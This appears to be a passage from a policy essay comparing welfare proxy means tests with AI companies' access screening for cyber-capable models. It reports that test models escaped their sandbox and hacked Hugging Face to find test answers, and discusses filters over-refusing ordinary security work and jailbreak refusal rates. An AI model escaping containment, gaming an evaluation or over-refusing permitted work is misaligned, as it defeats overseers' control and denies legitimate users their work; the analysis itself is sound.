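Leite and Kanth prefer to show coverage across the whole income distribution. Their example is a PMT programme designed to cover 17 per cent of a population in which 30 per cent are poor. It reached 65 per cent of the poorest tenth and 39 per cent of the next tenth, and these two groups received 61 per cent of the benefits. Many of the wrongly included households were poor or nearly poor. Kidd and Wylde's results for Bangladesh are similar: when the programme targeted the poorest fifth, most of the households it wrongly included came from the next fifth.

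This defence works better for inclusion errors than for exclusion errors. In Leite and Kanth's example, 35 per cent of the poorest tenth got nothing, and many of those families were well below the cut-off.

Kidd and colleagues object that defenders of proxy means tests relax the standard only when it helps them. In a simulated programme for the poorest fifth of Rwandans, 75 per cent of the households selected were in the poorest 40 per cent, but the programme left out 63 per cent of the poorest 40 per cent. Kidd and colleagues are right that anyone who counts selecting a household from the poorest 40 per cent as correct should also count leaving one out as an error. However, a programme with places for 20 per cent of households has to leave out at least half of the poorest 40 per cent, so only about 13 of those 63 percentage points are due to the formula.

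How much a programme reduces poverty is a better test of whether the errors matter. Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2018) assessed PMTs in nine countries in sub-Saharan Africa. According to Gazeaud, they found that a PMT reduced poverty only slightly more, on average, than giving everyone the same payment. If most of the errors were harmless near misses, the advantage would probably be larger, at least in countries where many people are not poor.

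The near-miss defence also depends on poverty being a matter of degree. It would do little to excuse an AI company that had given dangerous capabilities to someone who intended to attack a hospital.

### Better models and new kinds of data

Standard PMTs use a simple regression. Areias and Wai-Poi tested whether machine learning could improve on this for *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* by running a range of models on ordinary PMT data. They found few differences between the models, and even fewer that were large enough to matter. Kidd and Wylde mention earlier work in which alternative statistical methods were more accurate than ordinary regression, particularly among the poorest households.

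The gains are probably small because the traits contain limited information. Two families with identical answers get the same score under any model. More survey questions don't necessarily help much either. When Kidd and Wylde added possessions and education to an Indonesian formula, the share of variation it explained rose from 37.4 to 40.3 per cent. Adding questions about living conditions and recent misfortunes, such as a death in the family, raised it only to 40.5 per cent.

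Governments have also begun to use phone records and satellite images to identify poor people. Togo used phone data and machine learning to choose recipients for Novissi, its emergency cash programme. Such data may help most with the problem that Bah and colleagues identified, because they can cover people whom no enumerator has visited. But calling patterns are still a proxy for poverty, and a programme that relies on them can overlook people without phones.

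## What error rates to expect when screening for misuse

Economists could calculate that a simulated proxy means test missed 46 per cent of its target group in Bangladesh because they had records of what the households consumed. Nobody has a similar record of what applicants for an exploit-writing model intend to do, so any error rate for access screening is an inference. A few of these inferences are fairly safe because they depend only on misusers being rare, but the rest are closer to guesses.

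### No measurements of intent

An AI company can't fit a scorecard to its past applicants, because it can identify only the misusers it catches and never sees what the people it refuses would have done. If it refuses everyone without a security certificate, it has no record of how uncertified people behave with access, so it can't tell whether the requirement is pointless.

The same gap makes it harder to audit screening for AI misuse. An evaluator can visit a household that a welfare programme rejected and ask what it spends, but a rejected applicant for AI access would say their work was lawful whether or not it was.

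Intentions can also change after approval, so even a perfect reading of them on the day of the application would miss some misuse.

Companies can measure error rates for requests, because testers can write requests they know to be harmful and count how many the model answers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in one set of jailbreak tests for cyber misuse, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The equivalent of a miss rate was therefore 8.5 per cent for Astra and 41 per cent for Sol. According to Shah and colleagues, such tests show how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse more for accounts it assesses as higher risk, but gives no error rate for these assessments of people.

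### A worked example with rare misusers

This example again uses the invented pool of 100,000 applicants, of whom 20, or one in 5,000, are misusers. For simplicity, everyone else counts as a legitimate user. The company's screen stops 80 per cent of misusers and wrongly refuses 10 per cent of legitimate users. The second column of figures repeats the calculation with ten times as many misusers.

| | 20 misusers | 200 misusers |
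|---|---|---|
| Misusers stopped | 16 | 160 |
| Misusers admitted | 4 | 40 |
| Legitimate users refused | 9,998 | 9,980 |
| Legitimate users refused for each misuser stopped | 625 | 62 |
| Misusers as a share of everyone refused | 0.16% | 1.6% |

With 20 misusers, the company turns away about 625 legitimate users for each misuser it stops. With 200 misusers, the refusals are easier to justify, but the same screen also lets in ten times as many misusers.

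If π is the base rate, s the share of misusers stopped and f the share of legitimate users refused, the number of legitimate users refused for each misuser stopped is

f(1 − π) ÷ sπ

This screen refuses 80 per cent of misusers (s) and 10 per cent of legitimate users (f), so it is eight times as likely to refuse a misuser. A refusal therefore multiplies the odds that an applicant is a misuser by eight, from 1:4,999 to about 1:625. For half of the refused applicants to be misusers, the screen would have to refuse only about one legitimate user in 6,250 while still refusing 80 per cent of misusers.

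A refusal is therefore very weak evidence against the applicant. Feldman and colleagues want providers of biology models to share a list of users who have lost access through misuse. If providers added refused applicants to that list, most of the added names would belong to honest people.

These rates are for a single application. Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days. If each decision were independent, a misuser who applied up to three times would get in 49 per cent of the time instead of 20 per cent, and only one legitimate user in 1,000 would be refused all three times. Repeat applications with the same evidence will usually get the same decision, so the real effect is probably much smaller. Companies should still report error rates per person rather than per application.

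### Why the inclusion error rate misleads

In welfare, the inclusion error rate helps to show how well a programme selects households. When misusers are rare, it is tiny for every screen, including useless ones:

| Screen | Misusers admitted | Total admitted | Inclusion error rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 100,000 | 0.02% | 100% |
| A lottery that refuses 10% | 18 | 90,000 | 0.02% | 90% |
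| The screen in the example | 4 | 89,986 | 0.004% | 20% |

The lottery does not affect the inclusion error rate. The miss rate differs among the three, and companies should report their best estimate of it.

However, the miss rate covers only misusers who apply. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model and a passport check deters 980 of them. If the company admits 15 of the remaining 20, its miss rate is 75 per cent, although it has kept out 985 of the 1,000. Supporters of identity checks rely on this deterrence, but nobody can count the would-be misusers who never applied.

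### How informative the proxies would have to be

The bell-curve model that gave the error rates of an idealised PMT can also show how good a proxy for intent needs to be. Suppose every applicant has a propensity to misuse the capability, and that propensity and score are jointly normally distributed. Suppose also that the misusers are the one in 5,000 applicants with the highest propensity, and that the company refuses the 10% of applicants with the worst scores.

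| Share of the variation in propensity that the proxy explains | Misusers stopped |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 1% | 18% |
| 5% | 33% |
| 10% | 47% |
| 25% | 76% |
| 50% | 97% |

To stop 80 per cent of misusers, the proxy has to explain about 28 per cent of the variation. A typical PMT explains about half of the variation in consumption, so an equally good proxy would stop nearly every misuser. PMTs miss most of the intended households in small programmes because a programme for the poorest 5 per cent, for example, has only as many places as intended households. The company can stop a much larger share of misusers with an equally good proxy because it refuses 500 times as many people as there are misusers.

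These figures are probably too favourable to screening. They assume that everybody has a position on a scale, that misusers are at the far end, and that misusers therefore tend to have bad scores. But a tester who sells exploits to a gang may have the same certificates and employer as an honest tester, in which case the score would catch him no more often than a lottery would. The model also ignores applicants who deliberately improve their scores.

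### Background checks for work with dangerous pathogens

US rules for laboratories come closer to testing intent than a PMT does. A 2002 law requires the FBI to carry out a security risk assessment of everyone who will handle the pathogens and toxins on an official list. The FBI looks for disqualifying facts such as a serious criminal conviction or suspected involvement in terrorism. The number of people who fail shows how many applicants have such a record, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows what those people would have done in a laboratory or what the people who passed might still do.

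The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill. In 2010 the US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist, had sent them and had acted alone. Ivins had spent about two decades at the army's main biodefence laboratory, where he worked on anthrax vaccines. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. A committee of the National Research Council found in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

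If the Justice Department identified the right man, the attacker would have scored well on almost every proxy that AI companies now use. He had a reputable employer, a real need for the material and a long record of relevant work. The FBI's assessments didn't exist in 2001, but he would probably have passed one, since he had no known conviction.

Ivins's medical records contained better evidence. A panel of behavioural experts later reviewed them and concluded that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. Laboratories now have to assess the suitability of staff who work with the most dangerous agents, both before and after giving them access. Employers can do this more easily than AI companies can, which supports having institutions vouch for their staff. But employers can also fail at it, as Ivins's did over two decades.

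This case shows that a misuser may have excellent credentials and that a check for past offences can miss such a person, but one case isn't enough to estimate a miss rate.

### Monitoring for money laundering

After KYC checks, banks monitor customers' transactions. When software raises an alert, an analyst reviews it, and the bank reports the customer to the authorities if the activity still looks suspicious. According to Feldman and colleagues, anti-laundering frameworks are explicit that automated detection cannot be perfect.

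False alarms are very common. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, reported that a group of banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed suspicious activity reports on about 640,000, or 4 per cent. Law enforcement followed up a median of 4 per cent of those reports. If both rates hold across the group, roughly one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. A report that nobody follows up may still have been correct. The institute also has an interest in showing that the rules waste its members' money.

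Banks also seem to miss a lot of money laundering. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1 per cent of illicit financial flows. This does not measure how much banks miss, because a bank can report a transfer that the police never stop, and some criminal money never passes through a bank. But the estimate gives no reason to think that banks catch most launderers.

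Bank customers can tolerate so many false alarms because an analyst usually closes the alert before they hear about it. Refusing an application does more damage, so an AI company can't accept the same proportion of errors when deciding whom to refuse. Feldman and colleagues would keep screening for biology models closer to the banking approach. Flags would accumulate until they reached a threshold for review, and a person would have to look at the case before the provider suspended anyone.

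### Customer checks for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA to order often screen orders in two steps. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens. If it finds a match, staff check who the customer is and whether they have a good reason for the order. No public figures seem to exist on how many honest customers these companies refuse or how many dangerous ones they supply. In an authorised test that researchers at MIT reported in 2024, 36 of 38 companies shipped an order that screening should have stopped. The test tried the screens against one skilled team, but a miss rate would also have to include careless and unskilled misusers.

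The order of the two steps helps because the first can raise the base rate of misusers before anyone examines the customer. Suppose that in the invented pool only 1 per cent of legitimate users ever make a certain kind of dangerous request, but 18 of the 20 misusers do. If the company checks only the people who make that request, it examines about 1,018 people instead of 100,000. With the same error rates, the screen would then stop about 14 misusers and refuse about 100 legitimate users. That is about 7 legitimate users refused for each misuser stopped, instead of 625.

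The gain depends on legitimate users rarely making the request. That may be true of questions about making a particular virus more transmissible, but it isn't true of requests for exploit development, because penetration testers need exploits every week.

### What the AI companies have published

The companies have given only rough figures for how many users they admit. Anthropic's short list was growing to about 200 organisations in June, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* repeats OpenAI's April figure of thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Neither figure includes the number of applicants, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate.

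Anthropic has published more about the benefits. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported that its Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic surveyed only some of its partners and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The figure is good evidence that approved users did useful work, but it doesn't show how much more the refused users would have done or whether any approved user did harm.

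Both companies acknowledge wrongful refusals without giving numbers. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* warned that the company expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends, and said they might interrupt tasks that don't appear directly related to security. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many cyber defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Most of these warnings and complaints are about filters wrongly blocking requests, which is a different error from wrongly rejecting an applicant.

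The companies could estimate their exclusion error from counts they presumably already have. When misusers are rare, nearly everyone refused is harmless, so the overall refusal rate is close to the share of harmless applicants refused. In the example, the company refuses 10,014 of 100,000 people, or 10.01 per cent, and the exclusion error rate is 10 per cent. A company would have to leave out harmless applicants who don't need the capability, and count partial approvals separately. Anthropic, for instance, gives applicants for its higher tiers access to a lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of the application.

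There is less evidence about misuse by approved users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All the cyber cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. The only case of any kind that involved Fable or Mythos was one of illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical, so they can't be used to estimate a misuse rate.

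Even a clean record would prove little with so few users. Suppose that none of 200 approved organisations had misused Mythos and that Anthropic would certainly have noticed if one had. The highest misuse rate p that is still reasonably compatible with this record, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, solves

(1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives a p of about 1.5 per cent, 75 times the base rate in the example. To rule out a misuse rate above one in 5,000, a company would need to see no incidents among about 15,000 users, or 30,000 if it notices only half of all misuse.

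Some of Anthropic's cases also give reason to doubt particular proxies. An extortionist claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies he had broken into. If the claim is true, someone looking only at those payments would have taken him for a responsible researcher. In another case, attackers stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks, so checks on the company would have revealed nothing about the attackers. Anthropic adds that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because AI lets individuals run campaigns that used to require skilled teams.

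To estimate the error rates properly, outsiders would need the following figures for each tier:

- applications, full approvals, partial approvals and refusals, with individuals and small firms counted separately
- refusals that the company later reversed
- approved users removed for confirmed misuse, with stolen accounts counted separately
- how each case of misuse came to light, which would give some idea of how many go unnoticed

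### Cautious ranges

The ranges below are judgements. They apply to the decision to approve someone and leave out any harm that filters or monitoring prevent later.

| Quantity | Range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers as a share of refused applicants | Below 5%, and probably below 1% | Fairly high |
| Miss rate where the company asks only for identity and a description of work | 80–100% | Low |
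| Miss rate where the company also asks for credentials | 50–90% | Low |
| Exclusion error among legitimate users with a need who apply | 5–30% | Low |

The first range follows mainly from how rare misusers are. Even if one applicant in 500 were a misuser, and a screen refused every misuser but only 5 per cent of legitimate users, misusers would make up less than 4 per cent of the people refused. The range would be wrong only if misusers were much more common among applicants, or if a screen almost never refused legitimate users. Either is possible for a small programme that has attracted criminals' attention.

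An identity check stops people who are on a sanctions list or can't produce a genuine document. Someone with a valid passport, no record and a plausible description of their work will usually pass, so the miss rate among misusers who apply should be high. It could be lower if many of them are careless or already known to the authorities.

The range for tiers that ask for credentials assumes that the proxies explain between none and a tenth of the variation in intent, and that the company refuses about a tenth of applicants. In the bell-curve model, these assumptions give miss rates of 53 to 90 per cent. A tenth of the variation seems a generous upper limit, because most of the evidence concerns identity, competence and account security, which have little to do with intent. A company could lower its miss rate by refusing more applicants. For insiders like the attacker the Justice Department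 described, the miss rate is probably close to 100 per cent whatever the company asks for.

The exclusion range is lower than the 27 to 75 per cent that simulated PMTs produced, because a welfare programme with few places has to turn most households away, while an AI company doesn't have to turn away most applicants. The rate might be near the lower end for a defensive tier where most failures come from missing documents or mismatched names. The upper end is more plausible for a penetration testing tier, where a good small firm may have neither an accreditation nor two certified testers. These figures would be higher if they included legitimate users who never apply.

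If these ranges are roughly right, the invented example of a screen that let in 4 of 20 misusers was optimistic. A miss rate of 50 to 90 per cent would let in 10 to 18 of them, and the company would depend heavily on its safeguards and monitoring after approval. In June, Anthropic said that it had not yet built safeguards robust enough to prevent misuse of Mythos's cyber capabilities and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

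## Who is wrongly refused and what it costs

Companies wrongly refuse an estimated 5 to 30 per cent of legitimate users with a need, but this estimate covers only people who apply. Welfare economists have found that making a benefit harder to claim also changes who applies. A long form can put off people who don't need the money, which makes selection easier, or it can put off the people who need it most.

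### Burdens that sort people

Some programmes impose burdens on purpose. During the Great Depression, the US Works Progress Administration required manual labour in return for aid. Some food schemes subsidise only lower-quality food, so that people who can afford better food will buy it elsewhere. Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in 1982 that such a burden can improve targeting if it falls more heavily on the rich than on the poor. A morning in a queue costs a lawyer more in lost earnings than a casual labourer, so the lawyer is less likely to join. Everyone who queues wastes a morning, but that may be worthwhile if more of the money reaches the poor.

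*Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) shows that the same model can give the opposite result when the burden is mental effort instead of time. A lawyer can fill in a complicated form more easily than someone who left school at 12, so the form may keep out the person who needs the benefit more.

Paperwork can also give officials information about who qualifies. In a model that Kleven and Kopczuk published in 2011, a more complex application leads to fewer mistakes about the people who apply, but it also stops some eligible people from applying. A government that wants accurate decisions may therefore have to accept that some of the people it means to help never get the benefit.

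### Half a day's effort in Indonesia

Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2013), in *Self-Targeting*, tested a small burden on applicants to an Indonesian welfare programme in 400 villages. Program Keluarga Harapan pays about $130 a year for six years and is meant for roughly the poorest 5 per cent. In half of the villages, officials listed households with the help of local leaders as usual, interviewed those households at home and enrolled all that passed a proxy means test. In the other half, households had to travel a few kilometres to a registration site and queue to take the same test, losing about half a day's work.

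In the villages that required applications, recipients consumed 21 per cent less per person than recipients in the other villages, and the very poorest households were twice as likely to get the money. Applicants were also poorer than their observable traits predicted, so the decision to apply reflected poverty that the formula couldn't measure. But about 40 per cent of the very poorest households didn't apply.

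A household gains from applying if

p × b > c

Here p is its chance of passing the test, b is the value of the benefit and c is the cost of applying. The payments total $780 over six years. The poorest households rarely had more than a 40 per cent chance of passing, so applying was worth up to $312 to them. A household with twice the target income had a chance of 5 to 10 per cent at most, which made applying worth no more than $39 to $78. According to the researchers' model, selection improved mainly because better-off households expected to fail and so didn't apply.

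A heavier burden didn't improve selection further. When the researchers moved the registration site farther away, the numbers of rich and poor applicants fell in roughly equal proportions. Requiring both spouses to attend didn't help either.

### Office closures in the United States

Local offices of the US Social Security Administration help people complete applications for disability benefits but don't decide who qualifies medically. Deshpande and Li studied 118 office closings by comparing areas that had lost their nearest office with areas that would lose theirs several years later. They present evidence that the timing of the closings was effectively random.

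After the closings, applications fell by 10 per cent and the number of people who received benefits fell by 16 per cent. In the average postal area, this meant 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards each quarter. If the closings didn't change decisions on the remaining applications, nearly four in five of the missing applicants would have received benefits. By the same figures, about half of all applications succeeded before the closings. The closings therefore put off people who were more likely than average to qualify. The effect was largest for people with moderately severe conditions, little education and low earnings.

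Congestion at neighbouring offices accounted for more than half of the fall in applications, and distance for only 4 per cent. The average wait at those offices rose by about five minutes, and processing took 3.4 days longer. The number of applications that took more than 40 days rose by 70 per cent.

### Biometric checks in India

To stop fraud, India required stricter biometric identification from people collecting subsidised food. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) used randomised and natural experiments and found that corruption fell, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms.

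Jean Drèze and colleagues dispute part of this account. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India, they object that summaries of the study in the state of Jharkhand implied it had produced experimental evidence that biometric checks reduced theft from the ration system, when it had not. Both sides could be right, because the fall in corruption might appear only in the part of the study that wasn't randomised. In that case, the evidence that the checks themselves reduced theft is weaker than the headline result suggests.

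### Why the results differ

In Indonesia, the burden of applying was short and easy to understand, and most of the people it deterred had good reason to expect rejection. Letting people apply also gave a chance to poor families whom officials and village leaders had left off their lists. Those omissions don't explain the whole improvement in targeting, because Alatas and colleagues estimate that recipients were poorer than they would have been if every household had been tested.

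The closings took away help with complicated forms and added delays. People with little schooling probably needed that help most, and many of them were eligible for disability benefits. Americans already had to apply for these benefits, so the closings didn't bring in anyone officials had overlooked.

The Indian checks applied to people who were already collecting rations. To pass, they needed the right identity record and working equipment, neither of which has much to do with poverty. If a scanner fails to read a labourer's worn fingerprints, the family loses its ration however poor it is.

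### Burdens on applicants for AI access

A burden helps an AI company only if it deters misusers more than legitimate users. Waiting times and paperwork seem unlikely to do this. A gang that hopes to extort millions from a hospital can wait two weeks for a review, while a volunteer who maintains free software may give up after an hour.

Misusers may stay away if they expect to fail, as better-off households did in Indonesia. But applicants judge their chances from the list of accepted evidence. A self-taught researcher without certificates will also expect to fail, while a corrupt tester with certificates will expect to pass, so this kind of self-selection repeats the mistakes of the proxies. Identity checks are a more useful deterrent because they mostly discourage people who plan a crime.

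Some requirements, such as a photo ID, take effort but give the company information, while others seem to add mostly effort. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email to a successful applicant, explains that approval covers a single customer account, so a team with several accounts must apply for each. People who use Claude through another company's software need an enrolment link from that company. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, these links expire quickly and work only on platforms that support the programme.

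Delay may matter more than any single document, as it did in the US study. Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access already take longer than its two-week target. The company could use Deshpande and Li's measure to check whether the backlog is driving away good applicants:

(1 + ΔR) ÷ (1 + ΔA)

ΔR is the proportional change in approvals and ΔA is the proportional change in applications. For the office closings, the result is 0.84 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.93. A result below 1 means that the people who gave up were more likely than average to qualify. This holds only if reviewers keep the same standards. For AI access, the result would show whether the people who gave up were more likely than average to meet the company's criteria, not whether they were honest.

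Too few applications can leave out more people than wrong decisions do. If a share t of legitimate users with a need apply, and the company wrongly refuses a share e of them, the share left without access is

1 − t(1 − e)

Nobody knows t, the share of legitimate users with a need who apply, for AI access. Suppose it is 60 per cent, as it was among the poorest Indonesian households, and the company wrongly refuses 10 per cent of those who apply. Then 46 per cent of legitimate users with a need go without. Ending all wrongful refusals would reduce this only to 40 per cent, but persuading 80 per cent to apply would reduce it to 28 per cent, even with the same refusal rate.

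### Who lacks the accepted evidence

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards* directs independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters to Defense Access, because the higher tiers are only for organisations. But bug bounty hunters make a living by breaking into systems with permission, and may also need to develop exploits.

The approval Anthropic sent out in September unblocked basic penetration testing, red teaming and bug bounty work, but since Anthropic introduced its three tiers in October, new applicants have needed Red Team Access for penetration testing. A small business that could have qualified by describing its work may now also need certificates or an accreditation.

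Students and newcomers have no public record. A credited vulnerability report would help, but they have to find a flaw to earn one, and established teams with more capable models will probably find many flaws first. Screening may therefore make it harder for newcomers to build the record they need to pass it.

Applying for access takes more time per employee at a small firm. A bank can hand the application to its compliance department, but at a three-person firm one of the testers has to stop work to fill it in. Some experienced testers also have little to show a reviewer because their clients forbid them to publish anything.

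A hospital in a region where Daybreak isn't available may face the same attackers as a hospital elsewhere, but better documents or a shorter form wouldn't help it get access.

Neither company publishes refusals by type of applicant, so the size of these effects is unknown. A British proposal gives some idea of how few people a narrow credential can cover. Parliament may add a legal defence for security researchers to the Computer Misuse Act, which makes unauthorised access to computers a crime. As drafted, the defence would protect only UK nationals with current chartered status from the UK Cyber Security Council, and only when they scan systems. About 300 of 69,600 professionals, or 0.4 per cent, would qualify, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for researchers. Bug bounty hunters and independent researchers would get no protection.

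The defence would not wrongly exclude all of the other 99.6 per cent, because some of them never scan anyone else's systems and others could become chartered. The AI companies also accept a wider range of evidence. But the draft shows how lawmakers can wrongly exclude people by choosing a credential that is easy to verify without first counting who holds it.

### Blocked requests and refused people

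Most public complaints in 2026 concern filters that block particular requests, not screens that reject people. A request filter can affect people who never applied for access.

In April, people who develop exploits found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was blocking work it had allowed days earlier. PiunikaWeb, a technology site, reported that once a conversation had triggered the filter, even a harmless follow-up could fail, so researchers had to start again. Their only official remedy was to request an exemption through a form, and nobody knew how long approval would take.

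The complaints grew when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM, told TechCrunch that the model rejected "even innocuous tasks like reading a blog post" (*Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said in the same article that asking for secure code was enough to make the service switch to an older model. He suspected that the filter was reacting to keywords.

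A user screen can correct a filter's mistakes for the people it admits. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) said that Claude blocked his work one morning and Anthropic approved his application that afternoon. But approval doesn't always cover the model someone wants to use. In July, the Cyber Verification Program covered only Opus and Sonnet models, so passing it probably wouldn't have changed what Fable refused.

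These accounts show that the filters blocked ordinary security work, but not how often, because they come from people annoyed enough to post in public or talk to a reporter.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of a filter obstructing a defender began in July 2026, when OpenAI tested how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could exploit software flaws. The company had reduced the models' refusals for the test and given them no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) reports that the models got online through a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied packages to the test machines, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

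The attack reached Hugging Face through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's processing machines. The models stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. An AI-based monitoring system flagged the activity, and staff shut the intruder out. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets. It rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure, according to Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a review of the incident and described it for SANS, a security training organisation.

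Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what had happened. It first sent them to commercial frontier models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code. Staff then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the affected credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

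Hugging Face hasn't named the models that refused. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, Forlini (2026) mentions one model from a leading US company, while Hugging Face's account refers to more than one provider.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI asked for help revoking some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

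David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded that American models shouldn't refuse tasks that Chinese models handle. Hugging Face was more cautious and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Whether earlier verification would have helped

No AI company is known to have rejected an application from Hugging Face. OpenAI added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber only after the attack, and no public account mentions an earlier application to any such programme. The incident is therefore evidence about request filters and organisations that don't apply, but it provides little evidence of how well reviewers judge applicants.

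Anthropic and OpenAI both had verification programmes when SecureWorld published *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026), but neither had advertised a fast route for a company in the middle of an attack. The article reported an argument by Diana Kelley, head of security at Noma Security, that no frontier provider offered incident responders a verified way round the safeguards, which goes too far given those programmes.

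Verification beforehand would probably have helped with an Anthropic model. Cycode, a security company in the programme, explains that approval unlocks dual-use work. Analysing attack logs appears to be dual-use work, although the contents of some logs might still have triggered the filters for prohibited activities.

It is less clear whether verification by OpenAI would have helped Hugging Face. According to Axios, when OpenAI introduced its Blue and Red tiers in August, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 per cent of a set of advanced cyber requests. The version for Blue users answered 2 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, reserved for Red users, answered 95 per cent. Blue approval therefore made little difference to the test requests, but these included developing chains of exploits and bypassing logins, whereas Hugging Face wanted to understand an attack that had already happened. Blue also removed the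 filters that OpenAI runs around the model. If Hugging Face was using an OpenAI model, those filters may have been what blocked the logs, so verification might have helped.

Verification wouldn't have solved the confidentiality problem. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* as of July, Hugging Face would still have had to let another company store its attack logs, or remove the stolen credentials from them first.

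An application made during the attack might not have been answered in time. The AppSec Santa researcher got an answer in an afternoon, but Anthropic's current target for its fastest tier is two days, and Hugging Face finished its analysis in hours. Lee advises that "an exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is". Defenders can follow this advice and still apply for access early. An AI company could also encourage early applications by inviting organisations that attackers would want to target, much as officials in Indonesia's usual procedure visited households without waiting for them to apply.

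### What a refusal costs

Hugging Face lost less than it might have because its staff knew how to run a good substitute and had the machines to do it. At a company without that expertise or hardware, analysts would probably go back to working by hand while the attack continued, according to Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*. The substitute may not always be legal, since the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models in July, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

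When a refused user switches to an open-weight model, the AI company also can no longer monitor the work. This matters little if the user is honest, but a filter that leads both defenders and attackers to switch leaves the company with less evidence about both groups.

Deshpande and Li show one way to add up such costs. They counted the benefits that deserving people lost, the extra time applicants spent and the earnings they lost while waiting. They compared these losses with the savings in administration, the time saved by people who no longer applied and the money no longer paid to undeserving recipients. The office closings cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved, a net loss of $1.2 billion. If only people with the most severe disabilities count as deserving, however, the closings did more good than harm.

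Nobody has published a similar calculation for AI access, and it would have to include people who never dealt with the AI company. If the company turns away the maintainer of a widely used program and a serious flaw goes unfixed as a result, everyone who runs the program remains exposed. When the Social Security Administration turns away an eligible person, by contrast, most of the loss falls on that person and their family.

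## How applicants game eligibility rules

Once people know which traits earn a benefit, some will lie about those traits and others will change them. The simulations that measured the accuracy of proxy means tests mostly leave this out, because they use surveys in which families had little to gain from a false answer. Economists have studied in Colombia, Indonesia and India what happens when the answers affect who gets benefits.

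### Colombia's cut-off of 47

In 1994 Colombia began a Census of the Poor. Municipal officials interviewed families, and a computer program from the central government turned the answers into a score from 0, the poorest, to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined about 18 million urban records from 1994 to 2003.

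In the early years, many people thought that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose around mayoral elections. Some time after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 onward, far more people had scores just below the cut-off than just above it, and the gap grew over time. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which had no effect on anyone's benefits, show no such gap.

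Camacho and Conover also searched for families in the same municipality and month with almost identical answers. They found about 415,000 people with highly suspicious records. Of these, 97 per cent had scores below the cut-off, compared with about half of the people in a nationally representative survey. One municipality recorded interviews with roughly 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day and gave all of them a score of 31. Their records all listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk.

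When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, most matched the recorded scores, so the people who cheated had usually altered the answers rather than the scores themselves. But four municipalities recorded whole-number scores that the formula couldn't have produced.

The likely motive was to win votes, since the jump at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer. It seems to have been smaller in areas with more newspaper readers or many community organisations. There were also stories of people hiding possessions and borrowing children, so families may have cheated too. The manipulation was equivalent to 7 per cent of Colombia's health and social security budget, according to *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), which cites a later version of the study.

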